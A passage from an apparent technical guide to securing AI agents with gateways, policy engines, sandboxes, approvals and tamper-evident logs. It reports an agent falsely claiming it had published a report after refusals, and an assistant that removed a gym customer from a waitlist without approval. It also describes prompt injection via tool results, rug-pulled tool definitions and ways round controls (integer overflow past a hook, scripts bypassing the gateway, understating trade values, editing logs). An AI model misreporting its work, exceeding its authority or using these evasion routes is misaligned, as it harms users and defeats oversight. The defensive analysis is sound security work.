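            "arguments": {"product": "desk-lamp", "price": 1}}}

{"result": {"resultType": "complete",
            "isError": true,
            "content": [{"type": "text",
                         "text": "price: 1 is below the minimum of 5"}]}}
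```

MCP recommends passing errors like this one to the model so that it can correct the call. That helps with honest mistakes, but it also lets a manipulated agent try again with a price of five euros. A fixed minimum won't catch this, because it doesn't take into account that the desk is worth €900. The gateway therefore sends the session, tool and arguments to the policy plane, where a rule could compare the new price with the old one.

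If the policy plane allows the call, the gateway applies rate and spending limits. It should reserve the money before it forwards a payment. Otherwise, it could approve two €600 payments that arrive at the same moment, despite a €1,000 limit.

The gateway then adds the service's credential and forwards the call. For actions that are unsafe to repeat, it also adds a request key. MCP's own request ID can't replace this key, because Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires a client that loses its connection to resend the call under a new ID.

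When the result arrives, the gateway can check it against an output schema, if the tool has one, and remove anything the agent doesn't need, such as customers' home addresses. Finally, it records the call, the result, the tool's version and the policy decision. It should record refused calls too, since a series of them may be the first sign of an attack.

### Approved tools that change

The model reads every tool description it receives, so a description can contain a prompt injection. An administrator can look for one before approving the tool, but the server's owner can change the description afterwards. *MCP-38 (2026)*, a list of threats to MCP systems, calls such a change a rug pull. The term also covers changes to the tool's code, dependencies or the address it runs at.

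Changes of this kind are common, though most are probably innocent. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a survey of servers in the MCP registry, found that 40.6% of those with several versions had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same identifiers. In 4.2% of cases, the server had moved to another host, and the registry had no way to notify people who had already installed it. The registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions.

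Some client software does little when a tool's definition changes. *SchemaCaps (2026)* reports a test in which a file-reading tool kept its name and description but lost a sandbox restriction and gained a field for a web address where data would be sent. The official Python kit reported the change only if the developer had written code to receive the notice, and it sent the call under the looser definition. The security scanner mcp-scan gave no warning because the version tested compared only descriptions.

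A gateway can prevent this by pinning, or storing a hash of the approved definition and blocking the tool if the hash changes. Someone then has to review each change and may approve it carelessly, as Docker warned. In the *SchemaCaps* comparison, pinning whole definitions produced 2,004 requests for renewed approval, while pinning only the input schemas produced 1,197. The other 807 were for changes to a description or title only. Skipping those 807 reviews isn't worthwhile for tools from strangers, because an attacker would put instructions for the model in a new description.

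Pinning a tool's definition doesn't stop the code behind it from behaving differently later. *ProbeID (2026)* describes repeating the same test calls to tools on 16 servers. From day 22 onward, seven tools gave different answers, although every server still reported its original version. Some of this is normal, since a tool that reports current conditions should give different answers over time. The test shows only that an unchanged version number doesn't rule out a change in behaviour.

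The survey of the registry also recommends pinning the server's host and the hash of its software package. Pinning the host detects a server that moves to another address without notice. Pinning the hash detects an unannounced update, but only in software that the company downloads, because the company can't inspect the code on someone else's server. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked (2026)* explains that a publisher's signature proves where a release came from, but that the signed code can still include a hidden routine or compromised dependency. The administrator therefore still needs to review the code where possible and run local MCP servers in sandboxes with narrow network access.

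### Results that carry instructions

A benign, unchanged tool can still return a prompt injection that someone else wrote. The Model Context Protocol project cites an attack that did not require a malicious tool, in which a calendar server returned instructions contained in a calendar event and a code-execution tool carried them out.

An output schema helps when the result is simple. If a tool may return only a number, an attacker can't fit a sentence into its output. Email and web pages are free text, so a gateway can only search them for suspicious passages, and it will miss some.

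The gateway can instead restrict what the agent does after reading outside text, by requiring approval before any call that could send private data elsewhere. It has to track the whole session to do this, because a tool for searching email becomes much more dangerous when the agent can also post to websites.

### One interface for every tool

Kandasamy (2025), in *Control Plane as a Tool*, proposes giving the agent a single tool that hides all the others. The design is mostly a tool gateway, despite its name. The agent sends a request such as "find the products whose sales fell". The gateway validates the request, searches the registered tools for suitable ones, and chooses among them using rules or similarity of meaning. It then runs the chosen tool, checks the output and logs the exchange. Developers can add or replace tools without changing the agent's instructions.

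Kandasamy neither built nor tested the system. The comparison with MCP is out of date because it describes MCP as tied to Claude. Another problem is that the agent's request doesn't name a tool. "Fix the lamp's price" could lead to a tool that reads prices or one that changes them, so the policy check has to come after the gateway chooses a tool.

Zheng and colleagues tested a related idea on seven existing gateways. Four gave the model the full list of tools, and three gave it a few tools for finding the rest, although the model still made the final choice. To imitate a large company, the researchers added up to 1,500 real tool definitions that had nothing to do with the task. These are the average results for the model GPT-5.4:

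| Measurement | Full list | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no extra tools | 87.2% | 85.1% |
| Tasks completed, 1,500 extra tools | 83.3% | 85.6% |
| Time per task, no extra tools | 20.8 seconds | 30.1 seconds |
| Time per task, 1,500 extra tools | 64.1 seconds | 38.7 seconds |
| Tokens per turn, 1,500 extra tools | 233,300 | 12,600 |
| Successful indirect attacks, no extra tools | 47.2% | 30.9% |

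Each condition had one run of 150 tasks, so the small differences in completed tasks could be due to chance, but the savings in tokens and time are too large to be. The added tools never overlapped with the task, so search may work less well in a real company with several similar email tools.

Search also needs a capable model. With the older GPT-5.1 in the same harness, average completion was 47.5% with search and 75.3% with the full list. Completion was only 23.3% with one search gateway, because the model called tools that didn't exist instead of following the search steps.

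The indirect attacks placed instructions either in tools or in the data that the agent's environment returned. Search reduced the first kind, probably because the model read fewer tool definitions, but made no clear difference to the second. Nearly a third of indirect attacks still succeeded with search, so it can't replace the other checks.

### Redpanda's Agentic Data Plane

Another design focuses on keeping policy away from the agent. In *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents*, Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues (2026) describe the Agentic Data Plane, a product of their employer, Redpanda. It carries identity, policy and audit data in "out-of-band" channels, which the agent can neither read nor write.

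In the demonstration, one agent researches markets, a second recommends trades for clients, and a third sends the orders to a broker. When the second agent calls `get-positions` to see a portfolio, it doesn't specify the client. The gateway identifies the client from the agent's credential and adds the name to the call, so a prompt injection can't make the agent request another client's portfolio. The platform also records each model call and tool call as it passes through, rather than relying on the agent to report them.

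Trades above a set value go to a person for approval, and the agent's instructions don't mention the threshold. Akidau and colleagues argue that an agent can't avoid approval by misreporting a trade's value, because the platform applies the threshold after the agent has finished. However, the platform appears to apply it to the agent's own estimate of the value. Unless the platform recalculates the value from the order, an agent could describe a $90,000 trade as a $900 one. The agent can also learn something about hidden rules by noticing which calls fail.

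The paper contains no measurements. Akidau and colleagues report no attacks on the system and leave its delay and cost to future work. They assume that the platform is trustworthy and that administrators have written the policies correctly. The demonstration shows that such a system is feasible, but not how well it withstands attacks.

### What a gateway misses and what it costs

A gateway checks only the calls that reach it. If the sales agent runs `python fix_prices.py`, the script could delete every file in the working folder without any call reaching the gateway. The script could also contact the sales API directly. To prevent that, an administrator has to block the direct route at the egress proxy and keep the API's key out of the sandbox.

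Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, compared a gateway with other places to check an action. Shaw's own system, Oathpost, can apply the same policy at all of them:

| Where the check happens | What it can examine | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's program | All arguments, but no network destination | 39.5 ms |
| A coding agent's hook, which runs before each tool | The tool's name and input, as the coding agent reports them | 43.9 ms |
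| Egress proxy | The destination and the main fields of the request | 54.7 ms |
| MCP gateway | The tool's name and arguments | 91.8 ms |

The times come from one laptop and include the policy decision and a database record. A delay of 92 milliseconds would matter little to an agent that waits several seconds for each model reply, but a script that made 1,000 calls one after another would spend about a minute and a half on them. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control (2026)* reports a much faster controller, which added about 0.3 milliseconds to a file copy. However, it kept all its records in memory, and its memory use grew by 7.7 MB after 1,000 workflows. At that rate, a million workflows would take up 7.7 GB.

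A more serious drawback is that every agent loses its outside tools if the only gateway fails. Running several copies of the gateway reduces this risk, and MCP makes that easier because its requests are self-contained, so any copy can handle any call. The copies still have to share their counters. Otherwise, an agent could make 30 payments an hour through three copies that each allow ten.

By default, Oathpost lets a call proceed and raises an alert when it can't get a policy decision. This keeps agents working but would be a poor choice for payments. An agent may also be able to cause the failure. Shaw found that the hook for coding agents couldn't process whole numbers of 2<sup>53</sup> (about nine quadrillion) or more, so it didn't check calls containing them against the policy. With the default setting, an agent could get past a rule that limited a search to 100 results by requesting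 2<sup>53</sup> results. The MCP gateway handled the same numbers correctly.

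## Policy rules and human approval

A gateway, proxy or hook usually relies on a policy engine to determine whether an action may proceed. A policy engine is a program that compares a description of the action with rules an administrator has written.

### What a policy engine receives and returns

Suppose the sales agent tries to set the price of a €900 desk to €5, which the gateway's fixed minimum allows. The gateway could send the policy engine this description:

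```json
{
  "agent": "sales-agent",
  "acting_for": "sales-manager",
  "tool": "update_price",
  "arguments": {"product": "desk", "price": 5},
  "current_price": 900,
  "session": {"read_outside_text": true}
}
```

Only the tool's name and arguments come from the agent. The gateway takes the identities from the access token, looks up the current price and keeps its own notes on the session, because an agent that could supply these facts could also falsify them. In outline, the rules might be:

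```
refuse  if the user may not change prices
ask     if price is below 80% of current_price
allow   any other update_price call
refuse  everything else
```

The new price is less than 1% of the old one, so the engine tells the gateway to ask the sales manager first.

Administrators can write policy rules in Rego, the language of the open-source engine Open Policy Agent (OPA), or in Cedar, a language from Amazon. In both, the administrator states the conditions for a decision and the engine checks whether they hold. A Cedar request contains the identity of whoever is acting, the action, the resource and any further context. Cedar refuses the request unless a rule permits it, and any rule that forbids it overrides all the rules that permit it. OPA accepts structured data in any layout and can also return structured data. Because the rules are separate from the agent, a security team can review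 and test rule changes without altering the agent's code.

### Six ways to intervene

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) argues that ordinary policy engines aren't enough for agents. They evaluate one request at a time, so they can't assess a whole plan before it starts. They identify who made the latest request but not the people and agents who passed the work along. They have no built-in way to specify that a helper gets its parent agent's permissions minus a few. They also keep no record of earlier requests and return only yes or no.

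Some of these objections are overstated. OPA can return more than a yes or no, and a gateway can send the session's history with each request, as in the example above. Tallam considers that workaround slow and error-prone but doesn't test it. For practical use, Tallam suggests keeping an existing language for single requests and building the rest around it.

In the proposed architecture, a "reasoning plane" makes every decision, and four other planes (network, identity, endpoint and data) apply it. The reasoning plane is a policy plane, and the other four are groups of enforcement points. Besides allowing or refusing an action, the reasoning plane can intervene in six ways:

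| Intervention | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The action waits until a condition is met or time runs out | The engine rechecks the manager's permissions |
| Escalate | A person or a more trusted system decides | The manager confirms a 40% price cut |
| Narrow | The agent continues with fewer permissions | The agent loses outside email after opening a confidential file |
| Modify | The engine changes the action before it runs | A query returns codes instead of customers' names |
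| Defer | The action waits for a condition, and the engine decides again if a deadline passes | A security check on the sandbox has to finish first |
| Roll back | The agent returns to a checkpoint, and the system reverses completed actions where it can | The old prices return after a faulty update |

Pausing and deferring are similar, but they differ when time runs out. Under Tallam's definition, a paused agent resumes when the time limit expires, so a pause with a time limit would be a dangerous way to wait for someone's approval, because the agent could continue without it.

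Tallam identifies seven points at which an engine could intervene, from when the agent forms a plan to when the system seals its record of the action. Agent software generally exposes the point where a tool call goes out, but few systems expose the plan. Many agents choose one step at a time and have no written plan to check, so the engine has to infer where a sequence is heading from the calls made so far.

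### Authority passed from one agent to another

Suppose the sales manager asks a planning agent to deal with falling sales, and the planning agent hands some of the work to an executing agent that several departments share. Each has different permissions:

| | Read sales | Change prices | Send outside email | Delete customer records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales manager | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
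| Planning agent | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Executing agent | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Allowed for this task** | **Yes** | **No** | **No** | **No** |

An engine that looked only at the executing agent would let it email outsiders and delete customer records. Tallam instead allows only the permissions that everyone in the chain holds. If *K*<sub>0</sub> is the user's set of permissions and *K*<sub>1</sub> to *K*<sub>n</sub> are the agents' sets, the permitted set is their intersection:

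*K*\* = *K*<sub>0</sub> ∩ *K*<sub>1</sub> ∩ … ∩ *K*<sub>n</sub>

Here that leaves only reading sales figures. Adding another agent to the chain can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

In the full model, the system rejects any delegation that includes permissions the delegating agent doesn't hold. Each permission also has an expiry time, which later agents can't extend. If the planning agent's access to sales figures ends at 15:00, the executing agent's access ends by then too. Each party signs what it delegates, so an attacker would need a stolen signing key to forge a delegation.

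The intersection rule addresses the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone gets a program with more permissions than they have to act for them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint guide from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, gives an example. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. Under the intersection rule, the engine would refuse the deletion because the employee couldn't delete the logs directly.

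The same rule could stop the agent from installing the patch if the employee isn't allowed to do that either. Companies often deploy agents so that staff can get a limited service without having the underlying access. To keep such an agent useful, an administrator would have to give employees a narrow permission, such as "install approved patches through the update agent".

Current login systems make the calculation harder. Tallam notes that OAuth's method for acting on someone's behalf often keeps only the last link in the chain, so the engine may have no record of who else was involved. Even with a complete chain, a compromised agent can misuse the permissions that remain.

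### A rule with memory

Sometimes each action is acceptable but the sequence isn't. An agent may need to read confidential files and to send email, yet an administrator may not want it to do both in one session. A rule for this needs to remember what the agent has read:

```
when the agent reads a confidential file:
    session.confidential = true
    allow

when the agent sends data outside the company:
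    if session.confidential:  refuse
    else:                     allow
```

At 10:00, the agent emails a supplier to ask about a delivery, and the engine allows it. At 10:05, the agent opens `margins.xlsx`, which the company has marked confidential. The engine allows this too and sets the flag. At 10:10, a prompt injection makes the agent try to email the margins to a competitor, and the engine refuses. Without the flag, the engine would have allowed all three actions. However, with the flag set, it would also refuse a harmless reply to the supplier at 10:15, because the rule doesn't depend on what the message contains.

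Tallam gets the same effect by narrowing the agent's permissions. Once the agent reads the file, it can no longer send data outside by any tool, including, for example, a calendar invitation to an outsider. The rule still depends on detecting the read. A Python script could open the file without a separate tool call, so the engine needs reports from the sandbox as well as the gateway. Copies of a confidential file also have to keep its label, because the agent could save one and send it in a later session.

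Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a crude policy rule that refused all web requests and shell commands once the agent had asked to read a named sensitive file. Adding the rule to a sandbox and other checks reduced harmful attack runs from two in six to none. In the harmless runs, it refused all ten of the web requests and shell commands that the agent attempted after asking to read such a file, including four commands that only encoded a public file. In both runs of one harmless task, the agent used up its ten steps without finishing.

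Tallam also tested a rule with memory, but only inside a policy engine with simulated agents and enforcement points. The engine removed the correct permission after a confidential read and calculated the correct intersection for all 5,000 randomly generated delegation chains. With 32 rules, the average decision took about 5–15 microseconds. Shaw's decisions took thousands of times longer but included a database record, which suggests that evaluating rules accounts for little of the delay. No live model tried to get around Tallam's rules. The tests can't show how many real attacks the architecture would stop or how much useful work it would block.

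### CaMeL: planning without untrusted text

The rules so far judge what an agent does after a prompt injection may already have changed its plan. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, keeps untrusted text away from the model that writes the plan. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an order to the contact address on a supplier's latest invoice. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design, a "privileged" model sees the user's request but not the invoice, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For this task it might be:

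```python
invoice = get_latest_invoice("Nordic Desks")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the contact address", invoice)
send_email(to=address, attachment=order)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it reaches the second line, a separate "quarantined" model reads the invoice. This model has no tools, so hidden text such as "delete all orders" can't add a step to the program. The text could still make the model return the attacker's address, and the program would then call the intended tool with that address as the recipient.

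To catch this, the interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. The address's source is the invoice, and the order's permitted readers might be the company's staff and the supplier's registered address. Before `send_email` runs, a policy function checks these labels. It refuses the call because the attacker isn't a permitted reader of the order, so the injected text doesn't have to be recognised as an attack.

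Singh and Srinivasa report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark with tasks such as email, banking and travel booking, while an undefended agent completed 84%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all of the benchmark's prompt injection attacks. These results come from models that are now old. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the gap in completed tasks will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

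The method suits tasks whose steps are clear from the request. It is awkward for a request like "do what Anna asks in her email", where the untrusted text has to determine the next step. It also doesn't ensure that the text is true, so the quarantined model may pass on a false total from an invoice. Someone still has to decide who may read each kind of data.

Later work has tried to strengthen the design. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that some features of Python, such as the ability of programs to inspect and change themselves, make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. *CaMeLoT* adds a check on plans before they run, using temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies the separation to systems of several agents, where one agent's message can carry an injection to the next.

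### When an approved destination receives a secret

A check before a tool call and a sandbox have different information about the same action. Singh and Srinivasa set out the difference:

| Action | What the check before the call sees | What the sandbox sees |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | The path the agent gave | The file the path leads to |
| Write a file | The path the agent gave | Whether the real location is writable |
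| Send a web request | The service's name and the message | The network destination |
| Run a shell command | The command's text | The files and connections the command tries to use |

In one test, an agent tried to write to a protected file through an alias, another path to the same file. The policy check allowed the call because the alias looked harmless, but a sandbox blocked the change because it had made the real file read-only.

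Web requests were harder to control. Some tasks required a coding agent to upload a status report from a sandbox without network access, so a program on the host sent approved requests for it. The check allowed requests to the reporting service without examining the message. An attacker's text in the project files told the agent to include a secret in its report. These are the results for 18 attack tasks and 12 harmless tasks, each run twice:

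| Controls | Attack runs that caused harm | Harmless runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Check before the call | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Both, with the host sending approved requests | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Both, plus a search for lines from secret files | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox prevented all observed harm, but every task that needed the network failed. Sending requests from the host fixed those tasks but meant that secrets could leak again. Searching for secret lines helped, but the search looked for a whole line such as `CANARY_TOKEN=abc123`. In both remaining failures, the agent sent only the part after the equals sign.

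Singh and Srinivasa then did the opposite and permitted only a few exact messages. This stopped both attack runs, but it also refused both harmless reports, because the agent had typed a backslash and the letter "n" where the rule required a line break. After each of the four refusals, the agent claimed to have published the report. A revised rule that accepted either kind of line break let the harmless reports through and still blocked the attacks. The revised rule worked for one fixed public message, but a free-text report would be much harder to check.

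Another test used OpenShell with SafeAgents, a tool that scans proposed calls. OpenShell alone had no harmful results in 12 attack runs but completed only two of four harmless runs. When the host sent the requests that SafeAgents let through, all four harmless runs succeeded, but one attack sent out an entire encoded file of secrets in both of its runs. The program that sent the requests was the researchers' own, so the leak wasn't a flaw in either product.

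These tests show that such leaks can happen, but not how often to expect them. They used one small local model, attacks that didn't adapt to the defences, and two runs of each task. Even on these tasks, the true rate of harmful runs could still be about 8%, although none occurred in 36 runs. In another part of the work, the original detector missed three leaked secrets that the agent had encoded. Singh and Srinivasa also count a task as completed if it passes simple checks of its files and deliveries, which don't measure the quality of the agent's work.

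### Official guidance on permissions

The joint guide that ASD published with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK is the most detailed official guidance on agent permissions covered here. CISA (2026), one of the US agencies, announced it on 1 May. The guide advises organisations to give each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task needs, and to issue temporary credentials for high-impact actions. It also recommends checking every request against policy. A policy engine that checks permissions only at start-up could keep allowing actions after an attacker has taken over one of the agent's tools.

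ASD advises organisations to stop agents from changing their own permissions. An agent should pass on authority only with approval, or with an expiry time and a record of who granted what. These recommendations fit Tallam's model well, though ASD's guide doesn't require calculating an intersection.

ASD also says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, yet the same guide describes how to approve high-stakes actions. A company that strictly followed the first recommendation would rarely have such actions to approve. Organisations could reconcile the two by starting with lower-risk uses and gradually widening an agent's permissions, as a July notice from ASD (2026) suggests.

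In the US, standards for agents' identities were at an earlier stage in February 2026, when the standards agency NIST published the draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST used the draft to ask industry and government how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents.

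### Which actions need a person

ASD recommends that designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions need human approval. They should classify actions by their likely impact, the chance of harm and whether they can be undone. ASD's examples of actions that need approval include resetting a system, deleting critical records and sending data out over the network. It also advises holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Taken literally, the network example would require approval for all network traffic and make most agents useless, so an operator would normally approve routine destinations in advance.

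Tallam divides actions into those a system can reverse, partly reverse or not reverse at all, and requires explicit permission for the last kind. An administrator of the sales agent might apply this as follows:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a spreadsheet in the working folder | Yes, from a snapshot | Allow |
| Change a price | Partly, because customers may already have bought at the new price | Allow small changes and ask about large ones |
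| Email sales figures to an outsider | No | Ask every time |
| Delete customer records | Only if there is a backup | Check the backup, then ask |

Delaying some irreversible actions can make them reversible for a while. An email system can hold a message for ten minutes before sending it, and a database can hide a record for 30 days before deleting it. This gives people time to catch a mistake without approving each action beforehand, provided someone checks during the delay.

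Rules should cover an action's effect, whichever tool produces it. In an example from Tallam, a company requires approval for email to outsiders, but the agent invites an outsider to a meeting and the invitation sends them the details. A rule that requires approval for any transfer of data outside the company covers both emails and invitations.

A case from August 2026 shows why effects on other people matter. ASD (2026), citing an ABC News report, describes an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The user had wanted a place in a class and hadn't explicitly approved either step. To reveal the problem, an approval prompt would have needed to mention removing the other customer, not just booking the class.

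### What the approver needs to see

An approval request should give the action's exact effect, including the recipient, the amount and the full contents of anything the agent will send. It should also show who asked for the task, which rule triggered the request and whether the company can reverse the action. The approver needs to see the code or a reliable list of its effects before approving a script, and the current screenshot before approving a click.

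The details shown in an approval request have to come from the gateway or the target service, because a manipulated agent could misstate them. The approval should apply only to the action shown. If the agent changes the recipient afterwards, the gateway has to request approval again.

Even good approval requests fail if there are too many of them. If a team runs 20 agent tasks a day, each with 300 tool calls, and the policy sends 5% of calls to a person, that person gets 300 requests a day. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take two and a half hours, and the approver would be tempted to click "yes" without reading.

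Tallam warns that requests without enough context lead to this automatic approval, and Docker gave similar advice about the number of requests. Both warnings are plausible, but neither comes with a measurement of how often tired approvers miss harmful actions. An operator can measure this by mixing clearly labelled test actions into a trial system and counting how many the approvers refuse. Tallam proposes keeping the share of escalated actions within a target range, because a very low share can also mean that risky actions are going unreviewed.

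### Approval by a second model

A second model can review far more actions than a person can, and Claude Code's auto mode uses one to do this. ASD suggests using a second agent to check new tasks against policy. Its guide recommends approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person when the stakes are high.

The SafeAgents test shows how such a reviewer can fail. SafeAgents first scanned each call and sent only some of the suspicious ones to a model acting as judge. The judge received 18 calls and refused six. For the other 12, it gave no usable verdict, so SafeAgents blocked them by default. When Singh and Srinivasa later replayed the calls, the judge failed on the same 12 because it reached its 256-token limit before answering. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it refused all 18.

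The default setting prevented those failures from letting anything through, but it also made the number of blocked calls a poor measure of the judge's ability. The replay included too few harmless cases to show whether the judge could tell safe calls from dangerous ones. The scanner hadn't flagged the leaks of encoded secrets, so they never reached the judge, and a better judge wouldn't have stopped them.

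The judge and the agent also used the same model, so they may have missed the same problems. A different model might help, but a prompt injection could still mislead it if it read the same web page or email as the agent. Showing the judge only the user's request and the proposed action would reduce that risk, but the judge might then lack information it needs to assess the action correctly.

### Fixed rules and model judgement

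Madatha argues that a model can't be a trustworthy control for another model because neither behaves predictably. Fixed rules, by contrast, always return the same decision for the same facts, so an administrator can test them in advance and find the rule that caused a mistake. A persuasive email also can't create an exception to them.

The argument goes too far if it rules out model judgement altogether. Human approvers aren't predictable either, and an unreliable second check can still catch some of the errors the first one misses. Fixed rules also fail in predictable ways. One of Singh and Srinivasa's rules rejected a harmless report over a line break, and another let a secret through because part of a line was missing. A model could accept a 60% discount as reasonable in a clearance sale, an exception few administrators would think to write into a rule.

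Fixed rules can still work well when an agent's tools have clear names and arguments. Progent, a research system that checks every tool call against such rules, reduced successful attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%, according to Singh and Srinivasa. Without attacks, task completion fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. Under attack, it rose from 54.0% to 61.3%, probably because blocking the injected action often left the agent free to finish its real task. AgentDojo's tools are more structured than a shell, where a rule may be able to check only the text of a command.

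The two methods are safest together when fixed rules set the outer limits and a model can only make decisions stricter, for example by sending an odd but permitted price change to the manager. A model that replaces human approval, as in auto mode, has more power because its mistakes let actions through. Operators can limit the damage by not letting the model approve irreversible actions. Progent applies a similar principle to changes in its own rules. A solver (a program that checks logical conditions) verifies each proposed change, and any change that would give the agent more freedom needs approval.

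## Recording what the agent did

Suppose a customer buys a €900 desk for €540, and the company wants to know why. The agent may have proposed the price and the sales manager approved it, or a script may have changed it without going through the tool gateway. The company can tell which happened only if it recorded the steps as they happened. It also needs a way to link the steps that led to this price, since a busy service may have handled thousands of other price changes that day.

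### What to put in the record

These are three events from the sales agent's trajectory, shortened to the important fields:

```json
{"event": "e1", "parent": null, "run": "814", "call": "c-31",
 "time": "2026-12-04T10:02:11Z", "source": "harness",
 "model": "example-model-2026-11", "prompt": "sales-v7",
 "tool": "update_price", "arguments": {"product": "desk", "price": 540},
 "tokens": 6210, "snapshot": "snap-12"}

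{"event": "e2", "parent": "e1", "run": "814", "call": "c-31",
 "time": "2026-12-04T10:04:40Z", "source": "policy",
 "rule": "large-price-cut", "decision": "allow",
 "approver": "sales-manager", "approved_price": 540}

{"event": "e3", "parent": "e2", "run": "814", "call": "c-31",
 "time": "2026-12-04T10:04:41Z", "source": "gateway",
 "result": "desk changed from 900 to 540", "duration_ms": 180}
```

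Each event records its own identifier and that of its parent, the event that led to it. An investigator starting from the price change can follow the parents back through the manager's approval to the model's request. The model and prompt versions help when an agent starts behaving differently, because a change to either could be the cause. The snapshot identifies a saved copy of the sandbox, where the investigator can open the files the agent was using.

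The harness should record each request before it is carried out, and the gateway should add the result as a separate event. If a request has no recorded result, as with the unconfirmed invoice payment, the operator then knows to check what happened.

An approval record should also include what the approver saw. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, has a field for this, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*. Inspect also records the approver's decision, any explanation, and the modified call if the approver changed it. If the record shows that the manager's screen displayed only "update product: desk", the investigator can tell that the manager approved the change without seeing the price.

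### Four places to record an action

| Place | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The model's input and output, tool calls, and the results returned to the model | What a script does after it starts |
| Tool gateway | The tool's name, arguments and result, and the policy decision | Commands inside the sandbox and any call that bypasses the gateway |
| Egress proxy | Network destinations and, if it decrypts traffic, the contents of requests | Changes to local files, and the model's reason for a request |
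| Operating system | Programs started, files opened and connections made | The purpose of an action, and usually the contents of encrypted traffic |

Suppose the agent runs `python fix_prices.py`, which calls the sales API directly because the administrator has left that route open. The harness records the command and its output, "done". The gateway records nothing, but the proxy records 40 requests that change prices. The operating system records that Python opened `prices.csv` just before those requests. An investigator needs at least the harness and proxy records to connect the model's decision with its effect.

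How much the operating system can record depends on the sandbox. If the agent runs in a container, the host's kernel can record the programs it runs and the files it uses. If the agent runs in a microVM, the host can observe little more than disk and network activity. Recording individual programs then requires software inside the microVM, and an agent that controlled the microVM's kernel could switch that software off. An operator who chooses stronger isolation may have to rely more on the proxy and gateway for records.

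Shared identifiers connect the records. The harness can create the identifier `c-31` and send it with the tool call, so that the gateway can copy it into its own record. For web requests, the standard `traceparent` header carries the identifiers of the whole trace and the parent step. NVIDIA's *Struct BaseEvent* includes the `traceparent` value alongside an event's own identifier, its parent and the time.

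A script may not send that header, or may send a false one, so the proxy should also record which sandbox each connection came from. Investigators can then match the remaining records by process number and time. The times in agents' own logs are only approximate. For example, a log-reading library on Docs.rs uses the time when the model issued a command as the command's start time, because the logs don't contain the operating system's time.

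### Why the log belongs outside the sandbox

An agent that can write to its own log can delete entries or add false ones. A crash could also destroy the sandbox and any log stored in it. The harness, gateway and proxy should therefore send their events to storage that the agent can't reach, as Anthropic does with its session log. If the harness runs in the agent's sandbox, the agent could tamper with the harness's events, so another source needs to corroborate them.

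*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a harness's log. The log used a hash chain, as Airlock's does, but checking the chain revealed none of them. A separate log kept outside the harness revealed all 28. The test was small, but the result makes sense because a log can preserve a false entry unaltered.

Even separate recording software can miss actions or alter its records. UK AISI's *Changelog* for October 2026 lists a fix for agent commands that bypassed Inspect's transcript. Another fix stopped logged model inputs and outputs from changing when an agent later edited a message. An operator can look for such faults by running a few known actions and checking that each appears correctly in the log.

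Collecting and reading logs also carries risks. An agent could replace a log file in its sandbox with a link to a protected file, and a collector with greater privileges might then read that file. Inspect changed its file reading in October to prevent this. It also stopped importing files named in a log when someone recalculates the log's scores, because a hostile log could point to a file containing harmful code.

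### Detecting changes with a hash chain

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. In a hash chain, each event's hash also depends on the hash before it:

*h*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>i−1</sub> || *e*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *e*<sub>i</sub> is the new event, *h*<sub>i−1</sub> is the previous hash, and || means joining the two together. A real system would use a function such as SHA-256, but a toy function makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Shorten each event to its number followed by the price, so the three events become 1540, 2540 and 3540. Let *H* be the remainder after division by 997, and start with *h*<sub>0</sub> = 0:

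- *h*<sub>1</sub> = remainder of 01540 ÷ 997 = 543
- *h*<sub>2</sub> = remainder of 5432540 ÷ 997 = 884
- *h*<sub>3</sub> = remainder of 8843540 ÷ 997 = 150

Suppose the manager regrets the approval and edits the second event to show an approved price of €840. An auditor recalculates *h*<sub>2</sub> from 5432840 and gets 187, which doesn't match the stored 884. If the manager also replaces 884 with 187, the mismatch moves to the third event, whose hash should now be 177, not 150. If the manager replaces that hash too, the chain is consistent again.

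The last change is detectable only if someone has kept the original *h*<sub>3</sub>, 150, where the manager can't alter it. That copy can also be used to detect deletion of the third event, which would leave a valid chain ending in 884 instead of 150. Restoring the original events requires a backup.

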